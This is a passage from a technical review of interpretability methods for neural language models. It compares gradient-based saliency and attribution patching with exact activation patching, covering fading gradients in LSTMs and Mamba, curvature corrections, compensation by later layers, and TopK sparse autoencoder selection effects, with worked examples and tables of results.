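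It is unclear how often trained networks contain such exact redundancy. Mueller notes that, as of 2024, researchers had not demonstrated it in large language models, and that several causes of the same effect usually add up, so each still has a measurable effect. But text is often redundant. A review may call a film both "dull" and "tedious", and either word alone may bring a feature with an upper limit to that limit.

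### Fading saliency and fading memory

Saliency has a further weakness in recurrent networks: it tends to shrink for inputs that the network read long ago. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, trace this to the chain rule. The slope of the final output in an early input is a product with one factor for each step in between. They argue that in an LSTM, once the smaller terms have died away, each factor is roughly

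oₜ × (1 − tanh²(cₜ)) × fₜ

All three parts are at most 1, so the product usually shrinks as the number of steps grows.

This formula overstates the fading. The memory passes directly from one step to the next, so the output gate and the slope of tanh should count only once, at the end. Only the forget gates multiply together along this route. Over 70 steps, a forget gate of 0.9 reduces the slope to 0.0006 of its original size, but a forget gate of 0.99 leaves about half. In Hao's counting network, the forget gate is practically 1, and the first symbol has exactly the same slope as the last.

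Ismail and colleagues tested trained LSTMs on artificial series of numbers, each 100 steps long. Each series was random noise except for a block of values that was shifted up in one class and down in the other. They measured the overlap between the saliency scores and the block on a scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, they also trained an LSTM with an attention mechanism that gives each step direct access to all earlier inputs.

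| Position of the block | Accuracy of ordinary LSTM | Overlap, ordinary LSTM | Overlap, LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0 to 30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 0.103 |
| Steps 30 to 70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 0.124 |
| Steps 70 to 100 | 100% | 0.019 | 0.110 |

The accuracy column helps to separate a fault in the measure from a fault in the network's memory. With the block at the start, the ordinary LSTM did little better than guessing, so it had hardly learned to use the early steps, and low saliency there is correct. With the block in the middle, the LSTM was almost always right and must have used those steps, because the rest of the series was noise. The overlap was still zero to three decimal places, which suggests that the measure is at fault.

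The overlap score is crude, though, because it compares the size of the saliency values with the size of the inputs. A map with the right shape but very small values would also score close to zero. The maps themselves are better evidence. For the middle block, the ordinary LSTM's saliency appears only in the last few steps, where the input was only noise.

A test on brain scans supports the same conclusion. Ismail and colleagues trained networks to recognise which task a person was doing in a scanner, from recordings in which a rest period followed the task. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance. Yet more than 70 percent of the inputs in the top tenth by the ordinary LSTM's saliency came from the rest period. Removing that top tenth lowered the ordinary LSTM's accuracy by 2 percent. Removing the inputs that the network with attention ranked highest lowered the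 ordinary LSTM's accuracy by 6 percent, so it depended on inputs that its own saliency had ranked too low.

A network can remember something perfectly while its slopes vanish. Consider a single unit that follows the rule

hₜ = tanh(2hₜ₋₁)

The unit has two stable values, 0.958 and −0.958. Suppose the first word sets the unit to one of them and later words do not affect it. Each later step then multiplies a small change in the unit's value by 0.17, so after ten steps the slope of the final state with respect to the state after the first word is about 0.00000002. But replacing the first word with one that sets the opposite value changes the final state by 1.92, however many steps follow.

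*Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (Park, Ságodi and Sokół, 2023) describes this as a general property of systems with separate stable states. Such a system can hold one bit of information indefinitely, although its gradient with respect to the distant past tends to zero. A system with a single resting state loses both the information and the gradient, because disturbances of any size die away. *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients* (Ribeiro, Tiels and colleagues, 2019) also concludes that vanishing gradients and lost information are related but distinct. Hao's automaton network is an extreme case, since it tracks its state without error while the gradients for earlier symbols are practically zero after a single step.

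Replacing words can therefore help distinguish a faded memory from a faded slope. If swapping an early word for one with a different meaning still changes the feature many steps later, the memory is intact and the slope is misleading. If a wide range of substitutes changes nothing, the memory has probably faded, unless another word supplies the same information as the one replaced.

In some newer recurrent models, the memory itself does fade. State space models, such as Mamba, update their memory by multiplying it by numbers between 0 and 1 and adding new content. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove that in one layer of such a model, the slope of an output with respect to an earlier input shrinks at least exponentially with the number of positions between them. This bound holds for every permitted input, not just the actual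 one, so it also limits the effect of replacing an input, provided that the inputs on the line between the original and the substitute are also permitted. The total change in the output is the average slope along that line times the line's length.

Their experiments agree with this. They trained models to classify small images presented as sequences of 1,024 pixels, then added noise to some of the pixels:

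| Model | No noise | Noise in the first 32 pixels | Noise in the last 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.4% | 65.8% | 12.6% |
| Transformer | 58.0% | 44.7% | 53.5% |

Noise changes the first pixels by a large amount, so the slope alone can't explain why Mamba is insensitive to them. In a separate test, a Mamba-based language model with 7 billion parameters was also worse at retrieving a statement near the beginning of a long document than one near the end. A transformer of similar size did about equally well at every position.

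In another state space model, the fading can be seen without computing derivatives. *Structured Memory for Edge Language Models* (2026) writes a token's contribution to the final memory as a starting value multiplied by one coefficient for each later token. Every coefficient has an absolute value below 1, so the contribution shrinks geometrically. In passages of 512 tokens, roughly the last 256 dominated the memory.

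*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) tested several saliency methods on artificial data and found them unreliable for convolutional networks and transformers as well as recurrent networks, so recurrence is not the only reason saliency fails on sequences. The paper attributes the failure mainly to scoring time steps and features together. Scoring each time step first, and then the features within it, improved the results substantially.

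### A trained language model in which the methods largely agree

Gradient methods can track information over several words in a trained LSTM. In *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (2020), Lu, Mardziel and colleagues studied how a two-layer model chooses between singular and plural verbs. For example, a sentence that begins "The boys behind the tree" needs the verb "run", not "runs", although the nearest noun is singular.

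They used a form of integrated gradients that runs from the midpoint between the subject's singular and plural embeddings to its actual embedding, so the scores measure only the effect of the subject's grammatical number. They then divided the total among the routes through the network's gates and memory cells. In every type of sentence they tried, the largest positive share came through the same route, which enters the second layer's memory at the subject and stays there until the verb. Two of that layer's 650 cells stood out.

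Lakretz and colleagues had already found the same two cells in the same model by setting cells to zero and measuring the loss of accuracy. Their results suggested that one cell handles singular subjects and the other plural ones, but by the gradient measure, both cells play a large role for both. Lu and colleagues suggest that zero may not be a neutral value for number in this network. If zero favours singular or plural, setting a cell to zero reduces accuracy more on one kind of sentence than on the other.

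In their own replacement tests, they overwrote activations with their averages because zeros would shut the gates. On sentences with a second noun between subject and verb, the intact model got the verb right 87 percent of the time. Overwriting the main route from the subject reduced this to 51 percent, close to chance. Overwriting the matching route from the other noun raised it to 93 percent. Overwriting everything except the subject's route gave 70 percent, so other parts of the network contribute too.

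## Gradient estimates against exact patching in transformers

In transformers, researchers mostly compare gradient estimates with exact patching on activations inside the network. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Each layer adds the outputs of its attention heads and its MLP to this vector. The attention heads bring in information from other tokens, while the MLP is a block of neurons that works on one token at a time. A researcher can replace any of these outputs.

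Activation patching requires two prompts. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, used one that gives the city as Barcelona and asks for the country, and another with Beijing instead. The researcher runs the model on both prompts, then runs the Barcelona prompt again with one activation overwritten by its value from the Beijing run. If a is the original activation, a + δ is the new one and M is the output to be explained, the exact effect is

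Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Attribution patching estimates this effect from the gradient at the original activation:

Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

This is the token-swap estimate from earlier, applied to an activation instead of an embedding. (Δ is the new value minus the original, so its sign is the opposite of D's.)

Exact patching takes a separate run for every component, while attribution patching estimates the effects of all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Kramár and colleagues therefore use the estimates to rank the components and patch only the highest-ranked ones exactly.

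### The prediction as the target

In most of this work, M measures the model's prediction, for example as the log-probability of the correct next token or the difference between the scores of two possible answers. Both formulas still apply when M is a hidden feature h, but the path from the patched activation to the target is then shorter and leaves out the final softmax, which turns scores into probabilities.

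Both differences should make the gradient estimate more accurate. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested neurons in the last layer of the language model Pythia-410M. Attribution patching had an error of 40.9 percent when the target was a log-probability and 33.3 percent when it was the raw score before the softmax. In GPT-2, curvature changed much less along the patch in late layers than in the first layer, and late layers have less of the network after them. Gemma-2-2B showed no such trend, so a short path doesn't guarantee a good estimate.

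The gradient is useless for some targets. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, give the example of the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched prediction has moved from the original. It is zero before patching and can't be negative, so its gradient at that point is zero for every component. The squared change in a hidden feature h has the same problem, so a researcher who wants a squared score has to differentiate h itself and then square the estimated change.

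### The first comparisons

Syed and colleagues compared attribution patching with exact patching on the connections inside a small transformer that completes Python documentation. The relation was weak, with an R² of 0.27, and the fitted line had a slope of 0.531. They took the slope to mean that attribution patching overstates effects by about a factor of two.

The shallow slope reflects scatter more than a general twofold overestimate. A least-squares slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, which is close to the slope, so the standard deviations must have been almost equal.

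Some of the largest estimates were too high, however. For one of these connections, Syed and colleagues moved the activation gradually from its original value to its replacement. The output rose steeply at first and then levelled off, so the slope at the start predicted too large a change. The other outliers they checked behaved the same way.

The estimates were still good enough to rank connections. On two of three tasks, their top-ranked connections matched the circuits researchers had worked out by hand more closely than did the connections chosen by ACDC, an algorithm that uses exact patching. Syed and colleagues point out that hand-made circuits are an imperfect standard, so this is weaker evidence than a direct comparison with exact effects.

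### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

Kramár and colleagues searched Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters for components with a large exact effect but a small gradient estimate. Overestimates matter less in their procedure because exact patching soon reveals them. They found two common causes of the underestimates.

The first is saturated attention. An attention head scores each token it can read by comparing that token's key vector with the current token's query vector. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head uses those weights to average the tokens' value vectors. If only one key changes, the weight on its token follows the same S-curve as the toy feature.

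Suppose a token has an attention weight of σ(6), or 0.998, and patching its key lowers its score from 6 to −4. The weight falls by 0.980, to σ(−4), or 0.018. The slope at the original score predicts a fall of 0.025, about a fortieth of the actual fall.

To fix this, Kramár and colleagues calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. They multiply the change in each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes. On the Barcelona prompt, this fix accounted for most of the improvement among attention components.

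The second cause of error is cancellation between paths. A component can affect the prediction directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers add. If the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4, the total is 1. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is 25 percent too large in magnitude, it is −5, and the estimated total is zero.

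The proposed repair, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, which removes the paths through that layer and gives a new estimate. It then adds up the absolute values of these estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a 12-layer model where the whole indirect effect passes through one later layer, blocking that layer gives 5 and blocking any other gives 0, so the score is 5/11, or 0.45. This is less than half the true effect, but it may rank the component high enough for someone to patch it exactly. GradDrop needs a backward pass for every layer.

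Kramár and colleagues checked this explanation on the three neurons that GradDrop helped most. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, so other paths must have cancelled most of it. The third had no direct effect, so something else must explain it, perhaps two indirect paths that cancel each other. Cancellation also depended on the prompt, and GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts.

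Both problems can arise when the target is a hidden feature, if attention or several paths lie between the patched activation and that feature. Either repair can still miss an effect, so Kramár and colleagues also patch random groups of the remaining components and use the results to put a statistical upper limit on the largest effect they could have missed.

### Curvature in the rest of the network

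Zhang and Wang apply the Taylor argument from earlier to the whole error of attribution patching:

Δ − Δ̂ = ½δᵀHδ + remainder

H is now the Hessian of M with respect to the patched activation. The remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where L is an upper bound on how fast H changes along the line from a to a + δ.

For an activation with 768 entries, H has almost 590,000, but the correction doesn't require computing them all. The software differentiates ∇M · δ to get Hδ directly, then adds ½δᵀHδ to the original estimate. In the reported timings, the corrected estimate took a little under three times as long as attribution patching alone.

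The same quantity provides a warning sign, which they call the reliability score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

A score near zero means that curvature barely changes the estimate, while a score near 1 means that curvature could cancel or double the estimate. For the negation in the toy feature, R is 4.9, which correctly indicates that the estimate is unreliable. But R understates the error, which is 13.8 times the estimate.

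Among 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a score threshold of 0.3 flagged 89 percent of those with an error above 50 percent. It flagged 40 percent of all the estimates, and only 36 percent of the flagged ones had an error that large. The score is therefore better for choosing which estimates to check than for deciding which to reject.

Zhang and Wang also asked where the curvature comes from. They compared f″(z), the curvature of a neuron's activation function f at its summed input z, with the curvature of the final output as z changes, which includes the effect of everything downstream. The output's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as f″(z) in three families of models, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with ½f″(z)δ² produced errors above 750 percent, worse than no correction. They conclude that the main source of error is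 the downstream network's response to the patch, not the curvature at the patched component.

This conclusion is too strong for neurons. If a = f(z) is the neuron's output, the chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = M″(a) × f′(z)² + M′(a) × f″(z)

The effect of the neuron's own curvature on the prediction is multiplied by M′(a), a factor the local correction leaves out. The correction could therefore fail even if that curvature caused most of the error.

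Their results suggest that it often does. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4 percent when they patched the neurons' inputs and 6.2 percent when they patched the outputs. Kramár and colleagues note that exact patching has the same effect either way, and the downstream network is also the same, so the difference must come from f. The second-order correction reduced the error for inputs to 15.6 percent, which was still higher than the error for outputs with the plain gradient.

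The conclusion is safer for attention heads. Zhang and Wang patched each head's output, which has no activation function of its own, so the curvature has to come from later in the network.

### Where the correction helps and where it does not

For a typical attention head, the plain gradient was already accurate, with a median error between 4 and 8 percent in four models. The correction reduced this to about 1 percent or less. Effects were harder to estimate for the components that matter most. The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. In the names task, the model must work out which of two people received something. In the years task, it must complete a date with a later year, and in the facts task, it must complete a factual statement.

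| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, years | 7.4% | 0.6% | not tested |
| GPT-2, years | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
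| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The five-step version divides the patch into five equal parts and calculates a new slope and curvature at the start of each. This worked on the names task in Pythia-410M, where the one-step correction had more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang explain that the patch there was too large for a single Taylor expansion, which is also why extra terms overshot for the toy feature.

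The results on the facts task are harder to explain. If the output changes smoothly, going from one step to five should cut the error bound to a twenty-fifth of its size, but for Gemma-2-9B the error hardly changed. Integrated gradients along each head's own path should converge on the exact effect, but with ten steps they still left an error of 40.6 percent for Gemma-2-2B. The output may change abruptly between the sampled points, or the exact and estimated calculations may not have made quite the same change. Until the cause is known, these estimates are a poor substitute for exact patching on the facts task.

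Such errors can cause an important head to be ranked too low. One example is a head in the fifth layer of GPT-2 that researchers already knew detects repeated words in the names task. Its exact effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads, but attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. A researcher who kept only the top 20 would have missed it. The reliability score flagged the head, and the one-step correction raised its estimated effect to 0.404 and its rank to 12th.

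The error also depends on the size of the patched component. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 4.1 percent for attention heads but 45.4 percent for the whole residual stream at a token. This fits Kramár and colleagues' advice to rely on gradients mainly for small components. Replacing a word changes its embedding, which is the starting value of the residual stream, so it is closer to patching the whole stream than to patching one head. Gradient estimates of a word's importance may therefore have large errors too.

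Gradient estimates can work very well in large models. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared estimated and exact effects for the heads of Llama-3.1-70B on a pattern task. The ordinary correlation was 0.983, and the two top-20 lists overlapped by 95 percent, but the rank correlation across all heads was only 0.60. A few large effects can dominate an ordinary correlation, while a rank correlation gives equal weight to every head, including the many whose effects may be close to zero. The low rank correlation therefore hardly matters for finding the most important heads.

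### Correcting the estimates with a few exact runs

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many of attribution patching's errors on a single prompt have the same sign. They exactly patch a small sample of components with both high and low estimates, and add the sample's median error to every estimate they haven't checked. They use the remaining exact patches on the components with the largest estimates.

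For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, the correction lowered the average error by 17 to 26 percent compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. It also worked in Qwen3-32B, with about 1 percent of the neurons measured. The sample has to be representative. Basing the correction on the median error of the components with the largest estimates instead made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

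Errors can also recur across prompts. On the facts task, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in components' average effects by 75 to 79 percent. On the names task in Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure raised the error by 52 percent, probably because the earlier measurements favoured components with large estimates.

The same idea could help with hidden features if someone wanted to score every word of a long document. For a short sentence, exact replacement takes little enough computation to be practical.

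### When later layers compensate

Exact patching, which gradients failed to match in the comparisons so far, can itself be a poor guide to what a component normally contributes. *The Hydra Effect* compared two measures for each layer of a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next token, with the other layers' outputs held fixed. The total effect is the change in that score from ablating the layer and letting the later layers respond.

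For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablating a layer might also disrupt later layers. When the experimenters ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more. Some late MLPs that normally lower the preferred token's score also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. A layer that directly added 1 to the score would therefore appear to contribute only about 0.3 when ablated.

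This model had learned such backups without dropout, a training method that switches off random units. Dropout had earlier been suggested as the reason models learn them.

Whether the gradient is wrong in the same way depends on how the later layer responds. In these invented examples, a component normally outputs x = 1, ablation sets x to 0, and the final output is x plus a later layer's response.

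| Later layer's response | Intact output | Direct effect | Slope estimate | Exact effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight: −0.7x | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Gradual backup: 0.7(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Sudden backup: 0.7 once x falls below 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |

Agreement between the gradient and ablation doesn't rule out compensation by a later layer. If the later layer offsets part of a component's effect, or takes over gradually as the component is removed, the gradient already includes that response, so it agrees with ablation and both are smaller than the direct effect. The gradient misses the response if the later layer takes over suddenly.

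Later work suggests that models compensate for ablation in more than one way. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of what looks like repair is a counterweight that was already present and that ablation merely releases. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. Other heads had been suppressing the copied token, and this suppression had almost disappeared by the tenth removal, as a counterweight would. But backup heads also contributed more as more heads were removed. Cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to the selected backup heads didn't reproduce this response, so the backup heads must also react to changes that reach them by other routes.

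The direct effect can't replace ablation in general. Kramár and colleagues point out that it is zero for any component that affects the output only through later components, including every component at tokens before the last. Ablation also correctly measures something different, which is what the output would be without the component.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for hidden backups by measuring the effect of ablating each component twice, first in the intact model and then after removing a chosen set of important components. A dormant backup has little effect the first time but a large one the second, while an irrelevant component has little effect both times.

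### Compensation through normalisation and softmax

Transformers repeatedly rescale the residual stream to a standard size. Rushing and Nanda found that this rescaling alone can compensate for part of an ablation, so a specialised backup head isn't required. Suppose two components contribute (3, 0) and (0, 4), and the next step divides their sum by its length, 5. If the output adds the two entries, it is 7/5, or 1.4. Without the first component, the length falls to 4 and the output is 1, a drop of 0.4. If the divisor had stayed at 5, the output would have dropped by 0.6.

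In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in the attention softmax. In their example, a head gives three tokens the weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the tokens have values of 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. Removing the first token's attention score moves its weight to the second token, and the output is still 1. Removing the scores of both the first and second tokens moves all the weight to the third, and the output falls to 0.

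The gradient misses this too. Write sⱼ for the weight on token j and gⱼ for the slope of the output in that weight. The slope of the output in the token's score is

sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

In the example, gⱼ equals the token's value. The sum is zero because the first two tokens have the same value, which makes their difference zero, and the third has no weight. The counter network has the same problem with redundant inputs, but here the softmax creates it. Edin and colleagues tested seven language models and found this problem in every input, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset.

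The remedy changes only the backward pass. It recalculates the softmax with a higher temperature, which evens out the weights. If the weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, doubling the temperature raises the third to about 0.066, so the difference between its value and the others has more effect on the gradient. The method also holds the normalisation fixed and corrects for activations that the network multiplies together. Its average score on a benchmark for finding circuits was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best version of integrated gradients tested on every task.

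Yet when Zhang and Wang used the same method to estimate the effects of patching single components, it was less accurate than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. The two results are compatible because Edin and colleagues designed their gradient to estimate the effect of changing several attention scores together, while Zhang and Wang compared it with the effect of changing one component. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the joint change, and that the right choice depends on what the researcher wants to know.

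Compensation can hide a word's influence on a hidden feature only if it happens before the network computes that feature, since later layers can't affect it. For example, when someone replaces one of two negations, a head that feeds a negation feature may shift its attention to the other. *The Hydra Effect* leaves open whether later layers restore missing features or only the final score. To find out, someone would have to ablate a layer and record the features themselves.

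## Sparse autoencoder features

Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to read features off a network's activations, because a single neuron may respond to many unrelated things. An SAE has many more features than the activation has entries, but only a few features are nonzero at any one token.

The SAE first gives every feature a score. For an activation x, the score of feature j is

scoreⱼ = eⱼ · (x − b) + cⱼ

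where eⱼ, b and cⱼ are learned. A selection rule then turns the scores into coefficients. A ReLU rule keeps every positive score, while a TopK rule keeps only the k largest positive scores and sets all the other coefficients to zero. Finally, the SAE multiplies each coefficient by that feature's learned direction and adds up the results, along with a constant vector, to approximate x. The part of x that this sum misses is the reconstruction residual.

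In a TopK autoencoder, a selected feature's coefficient has the same slope as its score. If the feature isn't selected, the slope is zero however close the score is to the cutoff, so every word has zero saliency for it, as with an inactive ReLU. When the feature becomes selected, its coefficient jumps from zero to the cutoff, whereas a ReLU's output rises gradually from zero.

### A small change and a large jump

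Suppose an SAE has three features and k = 2. For simplicity, let each feature's score be one entry of the activation, and let its direction point along that entry's axis. Removing something earlier in the network changes the activation from (3.00, 1.01, 1.00) to (3.00, 1.00, 1.01).

| Feature | Score before | Coefficient before | Score after | Coefficient after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
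| B | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0 |
| C | 1.00 | 0 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

No score moves by more than 0.01, but B's coefficient falls by 1.01 and C's rises by 1.01. The slopes at the original activation predict that B's coefficient will fall by 0.01 and C's won't change. The length of the error vector divided by the length of the true change is 0.995, compared with 1 for predicting no change.

Integrated gradients of the coefficients don't help, because they average slopes and a jump has no slope. B and C swap places halfway along the line between the two activations. Integrating B's slope along that line gives a change of −0.005, but the actual change is −1.01. The completeness guarantee of integrated gradients doesn't cover functions with jumps.

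The scores change smoothly, so adding the predicted changes to all three scores and applying the TopK rule again gives the right coefficients. For the same reason, one can compute the saliency of words for an unselected SAE feature by differentiating its score instead of its coefficient, although the score's slope doesn't show whether the feature will be selected.

### Predicting the next layer's features

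*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) reports an experiment on how often this happens in real SAEs. The input is the coefficient of an SAE feature at one layer of a language model, and the explained outputs are the coefficients of all the features in another SAE at the next layer. Most of the results come from layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, a small model whose public SAEs have 32,768 features and select 16 at each token.

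Li took one token from each of 512 passages of held-out text and removed the selected features one at a time, subtracting each feature's coefficient times its direction from the activation. Li then ran the next block of the model to get the exact new coefficients. This is the replacement measure with zero as the substitute.

Removing one feature changed which features the next SAE selected in 74 to 89 percent of cases across five public pairs of TopK SAEs. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left it accounted on average for 73 to 84 percent of the squared change in the coefficients. Reducing a coefficient by a tenth changed the selection in 19 to 25 percent of cases.

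The gradient prediction comes from an attribution graph, which lists the slope of every score at the later layer with respect to each coefficient at the earlier one. The usual version adds the predicted changes only to the scores of features already selected. Li compared it with a version that adds the changes to all 32,768 scores and then selects features again. The table gives the median relative error, calculated as in the three-feature example.

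| Intervention on the earlier feature | Old selection kept | Selected again |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Halved | 0.702 | 0.042 |
| Reduced by a tenth | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Removed, SAEs with a ReLU rule | 0.075 | 0.022 |

The first three rows are for the Pythia-70M pair. The last row is for a pair on a version of the model trained on deduplicated text. A TopK pair on that version had errors of 0.794 and 0.128. The ReLU and TopK SAEs were also trained differently, so the selection rule may not explain the whole gap. But the gap is in the expected direction, since features that crossed zero under the ReLU rule accounted for only 5 percent of the squared change.

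Improving the gradient hardly helps without redoing the TopK selection. Kramár and colleagues' correction, which calculates the attention weights exactly, left the error at 0.731 with the old selection but lowered it to 0.072 with a new one. Most of the original error therefore came from the TopK rule, not from attention.

Whether a feature enters the selection depends on both its distance from the cutoff and how much its score rises. Li compared several ways of ranking the unselected features, using the true number of entering features to decide how many to pick from the top of each ranking. Picking the features closest to the cutoff was right 43 percent of the time. Picking those with the largest predicted rise was right only 2.6 percent of the time, presumably because most of them started too far below the cutoff. Ranking by the predicted new score, which combines the two, was right 85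 percent of the time.

Selecting again gives exact coefficients if the model's block responds linearly to the intervention, so any remaining error comes from curvature in that response. The error grows when several features are removed at once. When Li removed all 16 selected features together, selecting again gave an error of 0.670, slightly worse than the 0.631 from keeping the old selection. Integrated gradients of the scores, with five points and a new selection, reduced the error to 0.124.

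For this task, however, the exact calculation, which runs the block again, is also faster. On a data-centre GPU, 48 interventions at one token took 2.9 milliseconds this way and 10.3 milliseconds by gradient prediction with a new selection. On a laptop-class processor, though, the gradient method became faster at 192 interventions per token.

### Why better coefficients gave worse output predictions

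Li next tested whether the more accurate coefficients also predict the model's behaviour. The prompts were sentence openings that require a singular verb, such as "The author near the cabinets", and Li measured the model's preference for the correct verb form over the incorrect one. Li placed each set of predicted coefficients in layer 4, ran the rest of the model, and compared the resulting change in preference with the change the intervention actually caused.

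| Coefficients placed in layer 4 | Average error in the change |
|---|---|
| Predicted, old selection kept | 0.146 |
| Old selection plus random extra features | 0.185 |
| Left unchanged | 0.237 |
| Exact | 0.269 |
| Predicted, selected again | 0.285 |

Even using the exact coefficients did worse than leaving them unchanged, so the problem must be mainly in how the test uses them. The test keeps the reconstruction residual from before the intervention, although the residual changes too.

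In the three-feature example, the SAE reconstructs (3.00, 1.01, 0) before the change, leaving a residual of (0, 0, 1.00). Afterwards, it reconstructs (3.00, 0, 1.01), leaving a residual of (0, 1.00, 0). The problem is that C's contribution has moved from the residual into the reconstruction, while B's has moved the other way.

The true activation is (3.00, 1.00, 1.01). Adding the old residual to the exact new coefficients gives (3.00, 0, 2.01), which counts C twice and leaves out B. The old-selection prediction has B at 1.00 and C at 0, so adding the old residual gives (3.00, 1.00, 1.00), which is wrong by only 0.01. This error is small, even though the prediction's coefficients are badly wrong, because they fit the old residual used in the test.

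In the public TopK SAEs, the features entering and leaving the active set changed the reconstruction by a median of 1.25 to 1.72 times the actual change in the activation. The residual's change cancelled the excess. When Li supplied the new residual along with the exact coefficients, the model's output changed by the right amount, apart from rounding error.

The same mistake spoils predictions across two layers. Passing the middle SAE's coefficients to the next block without the change in the residual gave an error of 0.996 for the third layer's features, even though the coefficients were exact. Passing the whole activation change through both blocks by gradient, and selecting only at the end, gave an error of 0.053.

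The test covers one task and one pair of SAEs, so the size of the effect may not be typical. The mechanism is more general, and it matters for expected output deviation because replacing a word can change a TopK feature's coefficient a lot while the activation hardly changes. In the example, the coefficients move about a hundred times as far as the activation. The measured deviation is correct for the SAE feature, but it greatly overstates the change in the model's own state.

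### When the output is the target

Gradients did much better in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026). The researchers removed single SAE features from GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer changed. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, adding numbers and giving the last letter of a word.

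The gradient prediction is attribution patching applied to an SAE feature:

predicted change = −Σₜ zₜ (d · gₜ)

Here zₜ is the feature's coefficient at token t, d is its direction, and gₜ is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation at that token. Guo and colleagues compared this with a prediction from correlations. They fitted a line relating the output to the activation's position along d at the prompt's last token, using prompts with the same answer and length. The line's slope multiplied by the feature's average coefficient at that token gives the predicted change in output from removing the feature.

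The table shows how often each prediction had the right sign, for removals that had any effect.

| Model | Gradient | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

The figures in the second column are below the 50 percent expected from a coin toss partly because a prediction of zero counts as a wrong sign. The fitted line predicts zero for any feature that is inactive at the last token, even if the feature is active earlier and affects the answer. For 29 to 37 percent of the feature-task pairs tested in GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the line predicted almost no effect but the gradient predicted a noticeable one.

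More fundamentally, an activation entry can correlate with the output without affecting it. Guo and colleagues give the example of two entries that always have the same value, where only the second affects the output. The first is perfectly correlated with the output, but changing it alone does nothing. Taking a gradient or replacing one entry's value distinguishes the two, but no amount of ordinary text can, because their values never differ in it.

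The rankings can be misleading, as an example from Gemma-2-9B shows. The model completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that a correlation-based method ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The gradient closely predicted both results. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

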